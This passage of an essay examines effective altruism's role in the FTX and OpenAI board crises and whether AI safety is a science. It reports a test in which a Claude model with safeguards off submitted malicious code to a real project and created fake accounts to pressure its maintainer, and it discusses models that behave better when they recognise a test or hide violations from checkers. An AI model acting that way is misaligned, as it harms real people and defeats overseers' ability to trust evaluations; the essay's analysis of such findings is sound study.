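Cowen had found the same weakness in MacAskill's position. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, recorded months before the collapse, he asked whether humans should devote resources to destroying nature if its net utility were negative. MacAskill called it "a possible implication", though very unlikely to be the best thing people could be doing. He kept the theory and relied on the facts to avoid the conclusion, a defense that would fail if the facts were different.

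After the sentencing, critics attacked the philosophy itself. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, points to a Wired essay by the philosopher Leif Wenar, whose subtitle proposed putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial". He also points to what he considers a sensible reply by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. But one person's fraud is weak evidence against a philosophy. Bernard Madoff ran a far longer fraud without any such theory, and thousands of people have pledged a tenth of their income under effective altruism's influence without committing fraud. To show that the doctrine makes fraud more likely, a critic would have to compare fraud rates among its followers and among similar people outside the movement, which can't be done from one case. The case can show that the doctrine does little to restrain a reckless person who takes it literally.

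### What the movement's leaders missed

The defense that one criminal proves nothing is much weaker for the people who promoted Bankman-Fried. Morris (2023), in a hostile opinion column, relays Time's reporting that leading effective altruists heard as early as 2018 that he was a liar. Staff at Alameda had formally tried to push him out. About half of them left at one point, and many of those who left had friends in the movement. MacAskill and others still kept building up his reputation. His fortune also made up a very large share of the money effective altruists could expect, so they had an unusual amount to lose if he failed, even without fraud.

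Hindsight makes all this look more obvious than it was. Aaronson, in *The Tragedy of SBF*, complains of "a selective amnesia" in which respectable people now claim they always knew FTX was rotten. Professional investors missed the fraud too, and Sequoia Capital wrote off more than $200 million. But people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had warned the movement's leaders about his character, and the leaders were counting on his money when they discounted the warning. A movement that asks the public to trust its estimates of rare disasters should have judged this risk better.

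None of this changes the probability that AI is dangerous, and the bet is a problem for anyone who wants to use FTX as an argument against AI safety. A gambler like Bankman-Fried, facing a 5% chance that superhuman AI ends the world, would build it as long as success made the world about 5.3% better. Someone who objects to his bet should want a much larger reward or a much smaller risk. A 5% risk is not an extreme estimate, since the median researcher in Grace's survey gave at least that much. Domingos can avoid this conclusion because he puts the risk at 0.001%, but then his argument depends on that estimate, and the scandal adds nothing to it.

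### Five days in November 2023

The movement had formal power at OpenAI. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit, Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on its board as part of the arrangement. He left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year while at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had launched with $55 million. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined in 2018, was also on the board of the British charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism.

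A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and owed its duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, so it could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that departures, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's, had left the board with six members by the autumn of 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

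On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In a statement reproduced in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023), they gave as their reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Investors spent the weekend trying to bring him back. *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus felt sick at the prospect of investors overpowering the board. By Monday some 500 of about 770 employees were threatening to resign, and Sutskever had joined them. The number soon passed 700. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

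### Ideology or candour

Vinod Khosla, who calls himself OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed ideology in an opinion piece for The Information. He wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have set back AI's enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone. He also argued that companies do best under their founders and that good founders are worth the risk of bad ones. The piece discloses that his firm had money at stake, and he wrote it within days of the firing, when the board had told the public almost nothing.

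Some later evidence favours him. Toner co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman confronted her over it. Two days before the firing, senior staff worried on an internal channel that the press would paint them as a bunch of effective altruists. Sutskever, questioned under oath in October 2025, described discussions that an ordinary board would not have about its own company. He recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He also described a very brief discussion that weekend of a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and said he thought Toner was the director who most supported it.

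But those events better explain how two directors behaved once the crisis had begun than why it began. Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes they needed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. In his deposition he said he had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

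Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had no known stake in effective altruism. Her recorded testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 supports much of the complaint. She said Altman was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had little reason to invent grounds for firing him, since she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart.

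Toner has told much the same story since a 2024 podcast. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, report her testimony that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying that there was "no one single cause", but rather a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Altman rejected that description of him when he testified.

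Toner and McCauley have an obvious interest in a respectable explanation, but Sutskever had reason not to support one. When he gave his deposition, he still held a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He nevertheless confirmed under oath that the memo had stated his view at the time and that he had then thought Altman should go.

The law firm WilmerHale completed a review of the firing for the new board in March 2024. In its published summary, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It added that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board had no reason to flatter its predecessor, so the finding is useful evidence against Khosla. However, the new board did have a commercial reason to rule out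 safety problems.

In practice, safety and candour are hard to separate. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting a company lawyer's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed an internal safety review. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she doubted the nonprofit's oversight of the business just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who expects AI to become dangerous will care more about an unreliable chief executive than a director who expects a useful office product will. So effective altruism may have made Altman's alleged dishonesty matter more to the board without having produced the allegation.

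### How well the board judged

The board's case had gaps. Sutskever never asked the lawyer about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also did not speak to several others whose experiences the memo described. He said the experience taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

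David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance hired by Musk's lawyers, testified that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission and should not tolerate unreliable information from one. If the directors believed the memo, they could justify firing Altman without appealing to effective altruism, but they also needed a successor the staff would accept and a convincing public explanation. The jury at Musk's trial sided with OpenAI, and according to KTVU's *Live updates* the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's treatment of its charitable mission, so the ruling did not settle who was right about the firing.

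Wei Dai, a computer scientist long active in discussions of AI risk, wrote in a comment preserved in *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023) that effective altruists had provided Altman with money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good reason to trust him, avoided criticising him publicly, and then sprung a surprise attack. This criticism extends beyond the weekend of the board crisis. It is more damaging than Khosla's and resembles the complaint about FTX. In both cases the movement attached itself to an ambitious founder whose money or position promised influence, and its members acted too late on their doubts about him.

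Jaan Tallinn said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. His concession is significant because he had put millions into organisations and AI companies with links to the movement. McCauley had once believed that OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors. It gave way in five days, though at least as much of the pressure came from employees, many of whom had shares to sell.

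Altman has similarly conceded that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that its own kind of governance failure. He said this on a podcast that Musk's lawyer raised at the trial, according to California Insider.

One of the arrangements meant to restrain AI's builders failed at OpenAI. That matters if AI is dangerous, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the replacement directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience, and that the company disbanded two of its safety teams the following year. Domingos argues that humans will stay in control because they write an AI's objectives, but this does not settle which humans will have that control. At OpenAI, a majority of the directors could not keep their choice of chief executive in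 place for a week.

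## Whether AI safety is a movement or a science

A movement that misjudged Bankman-Fried and Altman could still be doing sound research on AI. Domingos's remaining charge is that AI safety organisations campaign for a belief and call the campaign science. No dated statement of his in those words has been found, so the charge has to be inferred from his remarks on related subjects.

Of the dated sources, Domingos's August 2024 interview comes closest to this topic. In its notes on the interview, Machine Learning Street Talk describes him as arguing for faster AI development and calling current efforts at regulation misguided. The conversation runs for more than two hours, but the chapter on regulation lasts only six minutes and no chapter covers safety organisations.

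The novel *2040* satirises an activist, Chief Raging Bull. Aaronson's *Book Review* describes him as a Democratic candidate who boasts of 1/1024 Native American ancestry and wants to dissolve the United States. Aaronson's account of the plot doesn't mention campaigners against AI. The heroes build PresiBot and improve it by letting citizens register second-by-second opinions on what it should do. That fits Domingos's belief that people can keep control of powerful AI, but it doesn't show what he thinks of those who doubt it.

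Quotewise's *In AI, Dario is the Baptist and Sam the bootlegger* credits Domingos with the more pointed line in its title, which is undated and presumably refers to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday liquor sales had support from Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and from bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were closed. On this reading, Amodei warns of danger largely out of zeal rather than greed, while Altman stands to profit from rules that burden his rivals.

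In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the claim about profit, arguing that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Altman did write in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, though he could still profit from the warning later.

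Zeal alone doesn't make research bad, but Domingos's charge would be serious if people in AI safety made claims that no observation could refute, relied on recruitment and shared belief where scientists rely on outside criticism, or demanded policies their evidence doesn't support.

The answer also depends on how one defines the field. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find that people in the field often define it more narrowly, by catastrophic risks from future systems. Having an aim doesn't make a field unscientific. Oncology, for example, has a practical aim and is still a science. But if a field admitted only people who already expected catastrophe, its members would agree on that conclusion before doing any research.

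### Claims that could turn out wrong

Rao complains that effective altruists and their allies are good at expressing uncertainty within a model, by saying 60% where they used to say 80%, but bad at doubting the model itself. Forecasts of extinction make this worse. If someone gives extinction a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because survival was the likelier outcome. If it does happen, nobody is left to score the forecast. Forecasters of ordinary events can make hundreds of predictions and check whether the things they call 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time, but nobody can do that for extinction.

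A more serious fault would be to count every result as confirmation. Suppose a researcher takes misbehaviour in a test as a sign that a model is dangerous, and takes good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding its intentions. Probability theory forbids this. If $D$ means that the model is dangerous and $M$ that it misbehaves in the test, then

$$P(D) = P(D\mid M)\,P(M) + P(D\mid \text{not }M)\,P(\text{not }M)$$

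A researcher's current estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous is a weighted average of the estimates they would hold after seeing it misbehave or behave well in a test, so if misbehaviour would raise the estimate, good behaviour must lower it. If the researcher starts at 20%, and a dangerous model would misbehave in 60% of tests and a safe one in 20%, misbehaviour raises the estimate to 43% and good behaviour lowers it to 11%. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and imitate a safe one perfectly, the estimate stays at 20% either way, and the test is useless. Good behaviour could raise the estimate only if dangerous models behaved better in tests than safe ones, and misbehaviour would then lower it. Yudkowsky explained this rule to his readers in 2007, so doomers should be familiar with it.

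Some forecasts do have dates. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away and that it was the forecasters' "modal" year. A modal year is the single most likely one, but it may still be fairly unlikely. Their median estimates were later, so an uneventful 2027 would be weaker evidence against their forecast than the title implies.

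Still, even a loose date is easier to check than Domingos's ten to a thousand years for AGI.

Pinker's own predictions were riskier and did badly. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) writes that he and Pinker argued in 2022 about why GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to get these right, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 did so easily. This record supports Alexander on how fast AI improves, which is a large part of their disagreement. It doesn't test his estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

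Quotewise credits Domingos with saying that doomers lose credibility as people get used to AI. That is also a testable prediction. Most Americans in the 2026 Politico poll still saw at least a moderate risk, though one poll can't establish a trend.

### Experiments on models that exist

Much recent work in AI safety makes no forecast. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were turned off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

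One incident like that could be a misunderstanding, because the model may have taken the project for part of the exercise. To test this, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. If a misunderstanding had caused the attack, the attack rate should have dropped, but *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that it didn't. When the investigators asked the model separately about such an attack, it often described it as harmful. Sceptics have argued that models which understand human values are unlikely to be dangerous, but this model carried out the attack even though it could describe the harm.

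Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The drop is good news only to the extent that they would behave the same way if they believed the situation was real.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct misbehaviour. Working with older Claude models, they compared several kinds of training and measured how the models then acted in a set of fictional dilemmas:

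| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases like those in the test | Better scores on the test, no improvement in separate audits |
| Advising people on ethical dilemmas | Misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories of AIs behaving well | Also helped |

Practice at advising other people also changed Claude's own conduct. The experiment could have shown instead that training changes a model's behaviour only in situations like those it trained on, which is roughly what happened when Anthropic trained Claude on cases resembling the test. The experiment's main weakness is that Anthropic ran it on its own product. Outsiders can't retrain Claude, but they can try the same method on models whose weights are public.

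Anthropic has since published a more discouraging judgement. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company selling Claude has little commercial reason to advertise this. Some results also count against alarm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, but its result would not have helped campaigners who wanted only frightening findings.

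### From misbehaviour to extinction

None of these experiments measured anything close to extinction. In his subtitle, Pinker promises "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", and one sensible way to draw that line is to separate misbehaviour that researchers can produce and count in existing models from predictions of what future models will do to humanity. Gary Marcus (2026) made a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* when he assessed the claims of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the companies believe, but found some of his other claims speculative or outside his expertise. He also argued that constant talk of the end of the world has made it harder to deal with the harm AI already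 does.

Even the step from a test to ordinary use is long. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of $n$ independent test runs. The highest true rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system that completes a thousand test runs without failing could still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day. This calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests, which it may not.

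For AI to cause human extinction, a far more capable system would have to keep such tendencies, escape notice, gain enough power to kill everyone and meet no effective resistance. Researchers can study parts of this sequence, but they cannot get a probability for the whole of it from experiments on current models. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, but people who forecast extinction from AI, including Domingos with his estimate of 0.001%, have no earlier cases to work from.

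### A community that teaches itself

Domingos's charge is harder to answer when it concerns the field's habits. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

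Much of this would be true of any science. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea of an epistemic culture by studying particle physicists and molecular biologists, who also share textbooks and take career advice from one another. Ahmed and colleagues show how a belief spreads, not whether it is false. In physics, however, experiments and rival groups eventually challenge shared errors.

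AI safety has less of that protection. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. A likely example is review by people with no stake in whether the conclusion is true. An essay posted on a forum can get dozens of expert comments within a day, but nearly all come from people who already accept the premise.

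In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) describes working in a junior job at the company from October 2022 to May 2023. By November he had decided that its high-level alignment research "just doesn't add up", because he couldn't see how training helpful, honest and harmless assistants would still work for much more capable systems. By December he felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments, so he resolved to work harder and find better evidence. When somebody announced at lunch that they were all there because of existential risk, a teammate answered that some of them just wanted to build cool things, and there was an awkward pause.

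This sounds like a group with a creed, but Vendrov also calls the leadership very responsive to criticism and says the company took an empirical approach. He wrote from memory three years later, paraphrased conversations, and warned readers not to take his account as a description of Anthropic. His doubt has still held up fairly well, since Lindsey's remark about poor generalisation concerns a problem close to the one that worried him.

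Critics inside the field have also attacked its premises. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that studies of AI safety had adopted an anthropomorphism that "approaches dogma". He was referring to the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solver must resemble an animal. Evolution made animals struggle to survive and reproduce, but AI systems have no such history. This objection is better than most of what Domingos has said on the subject because it challenges the basis of instrumental convergence, though a system could still seek survival as a means to some other goal. Drexler was also able to post it on the movement's own forum, which is evidence that the movement is not a closed sect.

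In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson divides people who worry about AI into Orthodox and Reform. He says the Orthodox feel a strong need to reject the norms of mainstream science because they think it moves too slowly to meet the danger. His own Reform camp wants to get mainstream science on board. Its prospects seem decent, since 72% of researchers in a 2024 survey that Alexander cites wanted safety research to get more priority. Aaronson shares the Orthodox camp's worry about AI, but his account of that camp fits Domingos's description of the field. The Reform camp is trying to do what Domingos says the field doesn't.

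### Policy ahead of the evidence

Parts of AI safety are plainly a movement, and their members describe them that way. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls it a movement in the headline and a field in the line below, and opens with a protest outside Anthropic's office. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content since it launched a digital media accelerator in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of the videos cover measurements of AI progress or odd behaviour in existing systems and leave out the direst forecasts. This may be good science communication or a gentler introduction to the movement's doctrine, and the makers' aims probably differ.

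Advocacy can also backfire. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that the doomers inspired the founding of OpenAI and its rivals by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful.

People in the movement disagree about what to demand. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one camp that tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies and another that wants binding standards like those for medicines. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas under voluntary commitments a lack of evidence mostly counts in the seller's favour. Experiments can't settle who should bear the burden of proof, because the answer depends on how bad one thinks each kind of mistake would be.

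Experiments can support some policies much better than others. The attack by Claude Mythos 5 is a good reason to test models in isolation and to let outsiders test them before release. The case for a worldwide ban on further development depends on the forecast of catastrophe, which the experiments don't establish.

Domingos's opposition to all regulation goes beyond the evidence too. According to Chace's *Pedro Domingos*, he agrees with Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known machine learning researcher, that the threat is not yet great and that the benefits of advanced AI are larger. That view might justify rejecting a pause, but not rejecting a rule that requires companies to report attacks by their models on real people.

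### Campaigning scientists

Other fields have combined research with campaigning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. They publicly called for an end to the gases' use in sprays about a decade before anyone reported the ozone hole. No one had yet observed any damage, but their calculation implied that certain chlorine compounds should be present high in the stratosphere, and other scientists found them using instruments on balloons.

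The biologist Paul Ehrlich also combined science with campaigning, but with much worse results. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and he campaigned for population control. Famines on that scale never came. Ehrlich and Rowland were both scientists who campaigned, so a critic could not have told from that alone which of them to believe.

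Public health and climate research have also combined science and campaigning for decades, and they cope best when researchers and campaigners can contradict each other. AI safety has only partly reached that stage, because the same few organisations often train the models, study them and lobby over them. Domingos argues that people will keep control of AI because checking its work is easy, a claim that can be tested without trusting any of those organisations. If capable models regularly hid violations from checkers who knew what to look for, that would count heavily against him, and if the checkers kept catching them, the doomers would have to lower their estimates of the risk.
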